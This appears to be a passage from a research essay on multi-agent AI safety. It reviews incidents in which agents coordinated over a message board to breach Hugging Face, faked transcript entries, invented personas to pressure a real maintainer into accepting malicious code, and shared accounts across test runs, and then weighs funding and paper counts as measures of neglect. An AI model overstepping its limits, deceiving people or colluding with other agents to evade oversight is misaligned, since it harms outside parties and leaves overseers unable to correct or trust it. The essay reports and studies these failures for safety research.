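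Agents sometimes restrained each other. One agent asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulative. OpenAI found that some agents refused to take part after reading the message board, and that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. A few considered it, but thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it.

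The evidence about the agents' reasoning has several weaknesses. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had also taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Around 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though all the fakes METR found were small tests.

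OpenAI also decided which period the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7–13 July. METR says it formally began on 26 June, but almost everything METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out most of the earlier behaviour in training, as well as the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

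### The AI Security Institute's tests

A similar incident happened later that month at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

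In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to support the change and to pressure a real maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

AISI attributes the pressure on the maintainer in this incident to a single agent, which controlled all the fake supporters, whereas Anderson describes it as agents coordinating. Agents did cooperate in other cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent in another run deliberately published its account details so that other agents taking the test could use them, and AISI found that later agents did reuse accounts left for them. However, TechSpot reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into an account that another agent had created.

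The incident is weak evidence that groups behave worse than individuals, since the worst action needed only one agent. It does show that agents in separate runs can help each other through the public internet. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but that figure is hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent if later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

It is also unclear whether the agents knew that they were targeting real people. This matters because mistaking real people for fictional ones needs a different remedy from knowingly deceiving them. iTnews describes an agent that thought the website hosting the software project was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test.

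AISI's set-up also contributed. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and mistakes in some instructions made agents believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when their instructions were correct.

### Four lessons and their caveats

In an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson drew four lessons from these two incidents and a third, a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers divided the work among Claude sub-agents so that each part looked harmless. The article appeared on 26 August 2026, the same day as the OpenAI and METR reports, which can be used to check it.

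Agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. Anderson thinks the group in the Hugging Face incident made its members' failures worse, but he mentions three facts that complicate this conclusion.

OpenAI's usual monitoring was off when the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The lack of monitoring helps explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they began cooperating.

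The models were also less likely than usual to refuse harmful requests, and the filters that normally block cyberattacks were off. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents would attack infrastructure. It is more relevant to AI companies' internal research, where agents may run with fewer safeguards.

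The most serious complication for the first lesson is that the agents may have been misbehaving before they met. METR found that agents typically discovered the message board while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 on the message board were disproportionately those already prepared to break the rules. The 90% who joined the attack came from this group. So the incident is good evidence that a group of misaligned agents can do more harm than its members could alone, but it can't show that a group of aligned agents would become misaligned.

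The second lesson is that copies of a model are likely to fail together. Anderson worries that many agents could suddenly turn to harmful behaviour in the same situation, even if none had a lasting harmful goal. METR's evidence supports this lesson more strongly than it supports the first. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Similar training and similar problems can explain why these agents acted alike, but contact between them can't. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, which is less likely to fail in the same way.

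In his third lesson, Anderson predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. He calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed. Agents sought help after getting stuck, and some began collecting access that would be useful to the group instead of working on their own tasks. But the group's main aim was still to pass a test.

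Anderson also cites the message board's return after OpenAI erased it as an example of how persistent groups might survive. However, METR's account indicates that newly launched agents built the later board, so the original group need not have survived. A habit from training may have persisted instead. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

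Fourth, preventing one kind of multi-agent failure can make another worse. OpenAI believes that the secret messaging grew out of training agents to work together, and it is now teaching its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training might have stopped the agent that obeyed "GO". But the agent that objected to emailing the dataset's owner had no more authority than the one that wrote "GO", so agents that learned to ignore all unauthorised messages would also ignore useful warnings.

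### Finding rates and causes afterwards

METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases show that such behaviour isn't confined to one company or laboratory. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many comparable runs there were or how many incidents went unnoticed. AISI noticed its case only after a general security system flagged unusual data transfers.

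More recent findings also suggest caution about causes. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, separate from the AISI case. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence selectively to justify its actions and had recklessly continued with tasks that could cause harm.

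This replaced a July diagnosis that relied on what Claude had written in its reasoning. Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the new review, Anthropic also generated alternative continuations of the transcripts and studied the model's internal activity.

Similarly, the agent that wrote "peers doing it" may have been influenced by its peers' behaviour, or it may have used that behaviour as an excuse for something it would have done anyway. Vaid's controlled experiments are better evidence of whether peers change an agent's decisions.

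METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and examine their training data. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from before and after the incidents. An investigation of the Hugging Face attack could go further by giving the same impossible tasks to agents with and without a message board, then comparing how many in each group attacked outside systems.

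That comparison would be hard to make with the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI encrypted and restricted that research model after the incident and METR could not query it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the attackers and might respond differently to its peers.

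## Funding and company attention as measures of neglect

The attack on Hugging Face showed that groups of agents can do real harm. Before paying for research on groups, a funder also has to consider whether the money might achieve more elsewhere. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has a standard formula for this comparison, and neglectedness is one of its three factors.

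### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A careers charity sets out a quantitative version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Each factor is a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
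- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying them cancels both percentages and leaves good done per extra dollar. The formula also works for an extra person. The table applies it to two invented problems, with invented numbers throughout:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Current yearly spending | $10 million | $100 million |
| Importance: good done by solving 1% of the problem | 1,000 units | 2,000 units |
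| Tractability: share solved by a 1% rise in spending | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Neglectedness: rise in spending from an extra $100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Good done by the extra $100,000 | 50 units | 10 units |

Problem B is twice as important as problem A, but A has a tenth of B's funding, so extra money does five times as much good on A.

Since the percentages cancel, anyone who could measure good done per dollar directly wouldn't need the three factors. *Against neglectedness*, an online essay, argues that this makes the intermediate terms irrelevant. Oesterheld (2017) argues more mildly in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that multiplying the factors gives the exact expected value under certain idealised definitions, but that people probably don't use the factors that way. They estimate each one roughly. According to 80,000 Hours, tractability is usually the hardest to estimate because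 it requires a forecast, whereas people can count the money and staff a problem already has.

The formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on, since any extra dollar would be an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, instead defines neglectedness by whether the work is likely to happen anyway. The two definitions can give different answers, because a problem with little funding today may attract plenty next year.

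### When an extra dollar achieves less, and when it achieves more

Low spending on a problem suggests that extra money would achieve more there only if returns diminish, meaning each extra dollar achieves less than the last. Returns diminish when people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks progress most likely rises with the logarithm of total resources, R, so an extra dollar is worth k/R, where k is a constant for that problem. For the same k, going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so each dollar does ten times as much in the smaller field.

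This fits some kinds of work better than others. Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that diminishing returns are common where benefits are modular, additive and independent, and gives the example of bed nets against malaria. A net protects the person under it whatever happens to other projects.

Researchers in a new field often have to define the problem, build tools and train newcomers first, so early projects may achieve little and later ones more. Returns diminish only after that. If a lack of tools cuts problem A's tractability from 0.05% to 0.01%, the extra $100,000 does 10 units of good, no more than for problem B. A small grant to such a field might be wasted, while one large enough to build shared tools would do a lot. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at very small scales, but isn't sure even of that, because early work also shows whether a problem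 is worth pursuing.

Work on some problems yields most of its value only once it is complete. *Against neglectedness* gives vaccines and the elimination of a disease as examples. Parts of multi-agent safety may be similar. For example, a reputation system for agents is of little use without a reliable way to identify them, because an agent with a bad record could return under a new name.

Money and skilled people can also run short at different times. A commenter on the essay suggested measuring effective resources as √(funding × talent). If funding quadruples and the number of skilled researchers stays the same, effective resources only double. Each extra dollar then adds half as much as before, and each extra researcher adds twice as much. A large grant programme could therefore make a field less neglected for donors and more neglected for people choosing a career.

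Finally, others may have good reasons not to work on a problem. Few institutes try to prevent ageing itself, partly because many scientists think it would be very hard. Christiano thinks aligned AI would help people solve the remaining problems. If he is right, that would be a good reason to spend less on the multi-agent ones now.

### The June 2026 funding call

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for technical research on how large groups of agents behave. The other funders are the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The call has four research areas:

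- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can repeat and compare experiments.
- The science of agent networks: how group abilities emerge, how networks of agents fail, and how to detect dangerous properties of a group.
- Agent infrastructure: stress-testing the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitments.
- Oversight and control: monitoring groups of agents in real use, tracing failures to particular agents and limiting the harm.

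Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, calls the shortage of testbeds the first major bottleneck, because it makes progress in the other three areas hard to judge. If that is right, the field still lacks basic tools, and money for testbeds could also make later grants more valuable.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the funding terms. Projects last one or two years, and applicants can request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious work. At those maximums, $10 million would pay for 33 smaller projects or 10 larger ones. Companies can take part in projects but can't lead them. Reviewers consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which is close to the Foundation's own test of neglectedness.

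The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists what the call won't pay for, including:

- the safety of individual agents, including defences against prompt injection
- work that mainly makes agents more capable, including better at cooperating in general
- training for cooperation that researchers test only on single agents or pairs
- solutions that need one party to control every agent
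- simple games, unless there is a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents
- standard identity or reputation systems that ignore what is special about AI agents, such as how easily people can copy them
- AI that helps people cooperate with one another
- purely conceptual or policy work

The call therefore covers the three subareas unevenly:

| Subarea | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
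| Coordination | Choosing what to tell which agents so that they miscoordinate less | General teamwork skills; fixes that need a single operator |
| Mixed incentives | Detecting collusion, making commitments believable, designing rules that reward cooperation | Simple games; training tested only on pairs |
| Emergent collective behaviour | Predicting and detecting abilities or goals that only the group has | Purely conceptual accounts |

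Emergent collective behaviour gets the most direct attention and has an area largely to itself. In *The Science of Agent Networks*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for ways to predict whether a group's abilities will jump suddenly as it grows. It also wants tests of whether agents would coordinate to resist shutdown, and cites the off-switch result of Agrawal and colleagues. For research on mixed incentives, the exclusions would probably rule out repeating the two-player experiments with Advantage Alignment.

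Coordination gets the least support. Leaving out general teamwork skills is reasonable, because companies that sell coding agents already have a commercial reason to improve those skills. Excluding fixes that need a single operator is more questionable. According to the call, most current multi-agent systems are teams run by one party, and OpenAI ran every agent in the attack on Hugging Face. Better central monitoring might have stopped that attack, but research on monitoring that works only when one company controls all the agents wouldn't qualify, so the funders are in effect leaving single-operator systems to the companies that run them.

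Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026. As of late October, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no announcement. The $10 million is therefore the most the funders may spend, and doesn't measure how much good research there is to fund.

### Other grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit that has since changed its name twice and is now Macroscopic Ventures. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* dates the commitment to May 2021.

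The Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants total roughly $3.7 million, much less than $15 million. The Foundation listed 12 grants up to December 2024 and five more by July 2025, with another four still to be published. The listed grants in dollars add up to about $3.1 million, and the rest are in pounds, euros and Swedish kronor. The Foundation also pays for fellowships, workshops and its own staff.

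Most of these grants concern mixed incentives. They include £10,000 for work on influencing how opponents learn, $450,000 for a study of negotiation and deception in language models, and $293,574 for research that uses simulations like GovSim to study how self-interested agents develop norms. Only a few focus on agents that share a goal or on patterns that emerge in groups. The June call therefore shifts emphasis towards a subarea the Foundation had previously funded much less.

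Some grants in the list wouldn't qualify for the June call. One is $213,707 for a Harvard project on helping human negotiators in humanitarian crises, which is about cooperation between people. Whether to include it depends on how broadly one defines the field. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, so comparing "multi-agent safety" with "AI safety" can mislead.

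Other funders support this research as part of wider programmes. The AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million, gave a grant to the University of Toronto to study how punishment regulates groups of language-model agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites work on multi-agent security, but the $4.5–5.5 million the institute awards each year is the total for all its grants.

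ARIA's *Funded projects* describes by far the largest sum, a budget of nearly £50 million (about $65 million at $1.30 to the pound) for a programme called Scaling Trust. The programme funds infrastructure and theory that would let agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. One team is designing ways for agents to interact, which is clearly multi-agent work. Another is embedding watermarks in robots' movements, and a third is providing data from automated manufacturing. These last two projects are less closely related to the failures in the experiments above.

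The formula's result depends heavily on whether Scaling Trust counts. Without it, the total is the Foundation's listed grants, which average a little under $1 million a year. If the June call pays out its full $10 million over one or two years, it adds $5–10 million a year and multiplies that total by between six and twelve. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do only a sixth to a twelfth as much good as before. If Scaling Trust counts in full and, for illustration, spends its money evenly over five years, the field would already have had about $14 million a year, and the call would add roughly 35–70%.

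Calculating the multi-agent share of all AI safety funding would require a total that includes companies' internal spending, but individual programmes allow a narrower comparison. The UK's Alignment Project has £27 million (about $35 million) and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in February 2026, according to a government announcement in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. The June call offers a bit less than a third as much. Some of the Alignment Project's grants may also cover multi-agent questions, so the two may overlap. ARIA's other large programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million for building AI with mathematical proofs of safety, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). Scaling Trust is nearly as large, so research on emergent behaviour looks neglected next to Safeguarded AI, but infrastructure for agents doesn't.

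### Why companies might hold back

Philanthropic money matters less if AI companies will do the research themselves. Delaney, Guest and Williams examined whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reasons to work on each of 11 kinds of safety research. For multi-agent safety, they considered three incentives:

- Reputation: when a single AI system causes harm, people know which company to blame. When several companies' systems cause harm by interacting, they may not.
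- Regulation: unclear responsibility also makes effective rules harder to write, so companies have less reason to prepare for them.
- Usefulness: customers want agents that work well with others. This incentive does favour research, and it grows as more people use agents.

Rivals might also have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets.

Delaney and colleagues also found no company papers mainly about multi-agent safety, and concluded that the subject might progress slowly without outside support. They acknowledged that DeepMind was doing more than their data showed. It had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests of cooperation among agents, and had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. Their analysis also left out what companies' leaders and employees care about. At the time, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of DeepMind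 sat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board.

The argument looks too pessimistic after 2026. Anthropic ran large experiments on bug-hunting, software projects, pricing and conflict. DeepMind published its study of cheating in a swarm and helped fund the June call. It also studied "agent traps", which exploit agents' weaknesses in hostile environments. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack and began changing how it trains its models.

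The weak incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe still apply, but mainly when agents from different companies meet in an open environment. In Anthropic's experiments, DeepMind's swarm and the Hugging Face attack, one company ran the whole group, so it could expect both the blame for failures and the benefit of fixing them. Nobody doubted who was responsible for the attack. The June call concentrates on open environments where agents serve several principals, which makes sense given these incentives, although it leaves out some urgent problems.

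OpenAI's response also shows that companies may pay attention only after something goes wrong. Some of its staff had already noticed the agents' messages in May.

### Multi-agent tests in system cards

System cards give a better idea of what companies routinely check before a release. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in them, and neither resembles hundreds of agents sharing a message board. The tests for Opus 5 measure what groups of agents can do, not what they tend to do. Vending-Bench Arena does reveal tendencies, but only among businesses competing in one simulated market.

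Anderson accepts that a test of one agent might, in theory, bring out the same bad behaviour, but it can't show how a group would develop or what it could achieve. As far as Anderson knows, every current monitoring system also examines one agent's activity at a time, and research by Makins and colleagues shows that this fails when an attacker splits a harmful job among several agents. Anderson also thinks Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, though generally thoughtful, underestimates how many agents could fail at once.

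Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in showing that its subject is neglected, but the count is easy to check because the cards are public. Its main limitation is that a card includes only the tests a company chooses to report. Anthropic's August experiments went far beyond anything Anderson found in the company's cards, so the cards are a better measure of which tests have become routine than of how much research a company does.

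### What the money doesn't show

Grant lists leave out most academic work that universities support through ordinary salaries and studentships. They also leave out relevant research that isn't labelled AI safety. Calvano and colleagues' study of pricing algorithms is among the best evidence on collusion, but a count of AI safety grants would miss it because it is economics. 80,000 Hours calls such work indirect effort and compares it to biomedical research that helps scientists understand ageing without aiming to prevent it. The charity usually counts only direct effort, then lowers its estimate of tractability because researchers in neighbouring fields may already have tried the most promising ideas. That adjustment could be large for mixed incentives, which economists and game theorists have studied for decades.

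Lists of grants also leave out companies' internal research. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, three agents worked for four hours in each of 120 episodes, a total of 1,440 agent-hours for each model tested. A university team would need a grant to pay for that much computing, but Anthropic paid for it internally, so it appears in no list of grants.

Other money is easy to count twice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* mentions $200,000 in connection with the researcher Christian Schroeder de Witt, and the Foundation's later list of grants includes £166,370 for his post at Oxford. These are probably the same grant. The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University received $500,000 from the Foundation and $3 million directly from the Foundation's donor. That donor gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic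 Ventures*. The total also covers work on AI welfare and preventing AI misuse, and may include payments to the Foundation.

The headline figures add up to about $97 million: the Foundation's $15 million, its $3.7 million in grants, the $3 million for the Carnegie Mellon lab, the June call's $10 million and Scaling Trust's $65 million. The Foundation's grants presumably came out of its $15 million, which lowers the total to $93 million. The total is lower still if ARIA and the Foundation pay their shares of the June call from money already counted, but the announcement doesn't give those shares. Without Scaling Trust, at most $28 million remains, and the Foundation's part of that has to last for many years.

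## Paper counts as a measure of neglect

Counting papers can pick up research that is missing from lists of grants. But researchers have to decide where to look, which papers concern safety and which of those concern several agents. They have made these decisions differently, and their figures for the multi-agent share of safety papers range from 0% to 18%.

### Papers from three AI companies

The 0% comes from Delaney and colleagues, who found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was mainly about multi-agent safety. The largest groups were 31 papers on improving human feedback and 19 on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

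To collect the papers, the researchers went through the companies' websites and searched an online archive of preprints, which are papers that scientists post without waiting for a journal to publish them. They included a preprint if its title contained certain safety terms and its first author worked at one of the companies. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

In an early summary, Delaney and colleagues counted 61 papers in eight categories, but faulty code had excluded some relevant papers. The corrected total is 80 papers in nine categories. The count for multi-agent safety stayed at zero, but another category that had been empty gained papers, so a zero in this data can result from a flaw in the search.

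The search rules also made some multi-agent work hard to find. The title of "Melting Pot 2.0", a paper on DeepMind's tests of cooperation, contains none of the safety terms. Other relevant papers had a first author from outside DeepMind or didn't appear on its website.

The same problem affected mechanistic interpretability, a much larger field. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the analysis, the DeepMind interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work from the period. He listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a broad definition, and two blog posts that he thought were as substantial as some Anthropic updates in the data. Delaney replied that neither search had found most of the papers, and declined to add them because that would treat the companies inconsistently.

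Conmy also thought two papers were mislabeled, but he had looked at provisional labels from a language model. Delaney explained that the researchers had since reviewed those labels and moved both papers to other categories. The serious errors therefore came from the search rather than the labels.

If the search had a 50% chance of finding any given multi-agent paper, it would have a 12.5% chance of missing all of three papers, but only a 0.1% chance of missing all of ten. On that assumption, the companies could easily have published a few multi-agent papers that the search missed, but not dozens. The 50% figure may be too high, though, because the safety terms used in the search seem to match interpretability titles better than titles like "Melting Pot 2.0".

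The three companies are also a small part of the field. Another commenter said they wouldn't be surprised if researchers outside them had published more papers on unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge) than the analysis found on all topics combined.

### Papers at three conferences

A tracker published in 2026 covers a much larger set of papers. It includes everything that three major machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards, except for NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers and classified 2,328 of them as AI safety. It then gave each of those one of 17 topics:

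| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. Control means getting useful work safely from AI that might be misaligned. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

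Interpretability has nearly 15 times as many papers as multi-agent safety, but multi-agent safety ranks ninth of the 17 topics. This result is consistent with finding no multi-agent safety papers among the companies' 80. If 1.9% of all safety papers concerned several agents, a random set of 80 would have about a 21% chance of containing none.

The tracker also shows how much Delaney and colleagues' first-author rule could matter. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the tracker's safety papers, but DeepMind led only 42 of them. Counting only the papers DeepMind led would miss more than half of those its researchers worked on.

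About three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 or 2026. The yearly total rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and the first two conferences of 2026 added another 999. If multi-agent papers followed the same pattern, about 34 of the 45 are from those two years.

This growth matters because 80,000 Hours defines neglectedness by the total resources a problem has, not its share of a field. Safety papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, so a topic with a steady 1.9% share would have doubled too. If its resources also doubled and returns were logarithmic, an extra dollar would have done half as much good in 2025 as in 2024.

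### How classification errors affect a small topic

The classifier rejected 53,466 papers as not about AI safety. If 0.1% of them were about multi-agent safety, the count for that topic would rise by 53 and more than double. Adding 53 papers to the interpretability count would raise it by only 8%. A small check wouldn't reveal the missed papers, since 1,000 rejected papers picked at random would include only one of them on average.

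Multi-agent papers are especially easy to reject by mistake. The classifier first chose between AI safety and three alternatives: truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. An abstract about whether two coding agents can add features to the same program looks like capabilities research, and one about agents that learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma looks like ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers have learned a lot about how groups of agents fail from both kinds of study, but neither needs to mention safety.

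Giving each paper a single topic also leaves some multi-agent papers out of the count. For example, a study of whether one AI system would collude with another that monitors it could go under monitoring, scalable oversight or multi-agent safety. If 1% of the other 2,283 safety papers also concerned several agents, allowing two labels per paper would add about 23 papers. The count can also include papers that don't belong, because an abstract may mention several agents when the paper's main subject is something else.

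The biggest omission is research that never appears at these conferences. Anthropic's experiments, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Hammond and colleagues' overview of multi-agent risks all came out as reports, and Calvano and colleagues published their study of collusion in an economics journal. Conferences are also slow. ICML chose its 2026 papers before the July attack, so the tracker doesn't yet show how researchers responded to it.

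### A review that includes preprints and blog posts

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers some of this missing work. It includes preprints and blog posts, mostly from December 2024 to November 2025. The reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of the topics and spent about two hours on each. They report collecting more than 2,000 links and keeping about 700.

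The review has a part called "Multi-agent first" with 62 entries, but the name is misleading. Only two of its six headings are about aligning several AI systems:

| Heading | Entries | Estimated full-time staff | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 | Models of how AI agents interact |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 | Ways to test and audit groups of agents |
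| Aligning to context | 8 | 5 | Fitting AI into human roles and practices |
| Aligning to the social contract | 8 | 5–10 | Principles that citizens could agree on |
| Aligned to who? | 9 | 5–15 | Differences between people's values |
| Aligning what? | 13 | 5–10 | Aligning institutions, cultures and other processes |

The other 38 entries mostly concern whose values AI should follow, or what people should align besides individual agents, and these questions arise even with one AI system. But the boundary isn't sharp. "Aligning what?" includes an essay by Critch on the multiplicity thesis, which is about many AI systems. Under "Tools", *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* uses ideas from game theory to train a model on people's preferences, so it isn't really about groups of agents.

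*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, *Distributional AGI Safety* and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* each appear under two of the six headings, so the 62 entries cover at most 59 different works.

The totals beside the review's headings add up to 826 entries, again with some repeats. The 24 entries on several AI systems make up 2.9% of these, and the whole multi-agent part makes up 7.5%. Interpretability has 202 entries, about eight times as many as the 24 on several AI systems, compared with nearly 15 times as many in the tracker.

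How neglected control appears depends heavily on the source. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, and the tracker found 9 in nearly eight years of conferences. Arb Research's review lists 22 entries for a single year, almost as many as for aligning several AI systems. A funder who relied on the tracker would think control was five times as neglected as multi-agent safety, while the review suggests that they receive similar attention.

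The staff estimates are probably a better measure of neglect than paper counts, because the formula is about resources and papers are what those resources produce. Arb Research estimates that 20–25 full-time staff work on theory and tools for aligning several AI systems, though the true number may be lower because it lists some researchers under both headings. It estimates that over 500 people work on adjusting models through their outputs, which is how most companies train them to behave well. One more researcher would enlarge the first group by 4–5% and the second by less than 0.2%.

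These are rough guesses, and multi-agent work isn't the smallest area on the list. Several kinds of theoretical research have an estimate of 1–10 people. The multi-agent figures also predate the 2026 funding call and that year's large company experiments.

The review contains some errors that the reviewers missed. A commenter from an organisation listed in another part of the review reported that three of the organisation's entries linked to the right pages but had made-up titles, and that a critique listed in the same part didn't exist. Wrong titles don't change a count if the links are real, but they could mislead anyone who sorts the entries by title.

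### Why the shares differ so much

The highest share, 18%, comes from *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on checking that AI agents work as they should. It assigned 47 of its 262 papers mainly to multi-agent systems. The share is high partly because the review starts with papers about agents, which leaves out most of the interpretability and training research that dominates the other counts.

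| Count | What it covers | Multi-agent papers or entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Safety papers from three companies | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| Conference tracker | Safety papers at three conferences | 45 of 2,328 | 1.9% |
| Arb Research, two headings | One year of technical safety research | 24 of 826 | 2.9% |
| Arb Research, all six headings | The same | 62 of 826 | 7.5% |
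| *Beyond Component Testing* | Papers on validating AI agents | 47 of 262 | 18% |

The paper counts vary much less than the shares. The tracker and the validation review found 45 and 47 papers, but their shares differ by a factor of nine. Anyone who quotes a percentage as evidence of neglect therefore needs to say what it is a percentage of.

Changing the definition of safety also changes the mix of topics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that used a broad definition, found that a significant portion of the literature was about safe reinforcement learning and that "agent" was one of the most prominent words. In that research, an agent is often a single robot or program learning by trial and error. Counting the papers that contain the word "agent" would therefore greatly overstate how many are about groups of agents.

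A topic's share of papers can fall even as research on it grows. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at machine-learning and AI ethics conferences, found that research on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Applied to the tracker's totals for those years, 26 and 744, these shares would mean a rise from about 15 papers to about 240. This estimate is rough because the tracker covers a slightly different set of conferences.

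A small topic's share of papers is less stable than a large one's. *Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations, which studies the theory of what agents are, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6% over the same period. In a year with only 26 safety papers, 17.6% would be four or five papers, so a couple more could change the figure a lot. A yearly share for multi-agent safety would have the same problem in the early years.

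### Research that doesn't call itself safety

The most important choice in counting papers is whether to include multi-agent reinforcement learning and the economics of collusion. Researchers in both fields study how agents behave when their rewards depend on one another, but they usually don't call their work AI safety. Delaney and colleagues left out DeepMind research of this kind. The tracker includes such papers only if its classifier labels them as related to safety, and its sources include no economics journals.

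Whether to leave this work out depends on the purpose of the count. A funder who wants to know how many people are trying to make groups of AI agents safe can reasonably ignore a paper on how petrol stations set prices, but one deciding what an extra study of collusion would add has to include economics papers.

Older research often needs new tests before it can be applied to language models. Experiments with language models used the economists' measures of competition, but Calvano and colleagues' finding that pricing programs learn slowly did not carry over. Counting every economics paper as a direct test of AI agents would therefore make the problem look less neglected than it is.

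Counting papers also doesn't measure how much each one contributes. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered several large experiments, but it would count as one publication, the same as a short theoretical note. In the forum post on the company data, Stein-Perlman called paper counts crude because they don't account for quality and can miss valuable work that isn't a paper. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought counting papers wasn't a good way to compare research inside and outside the companies.

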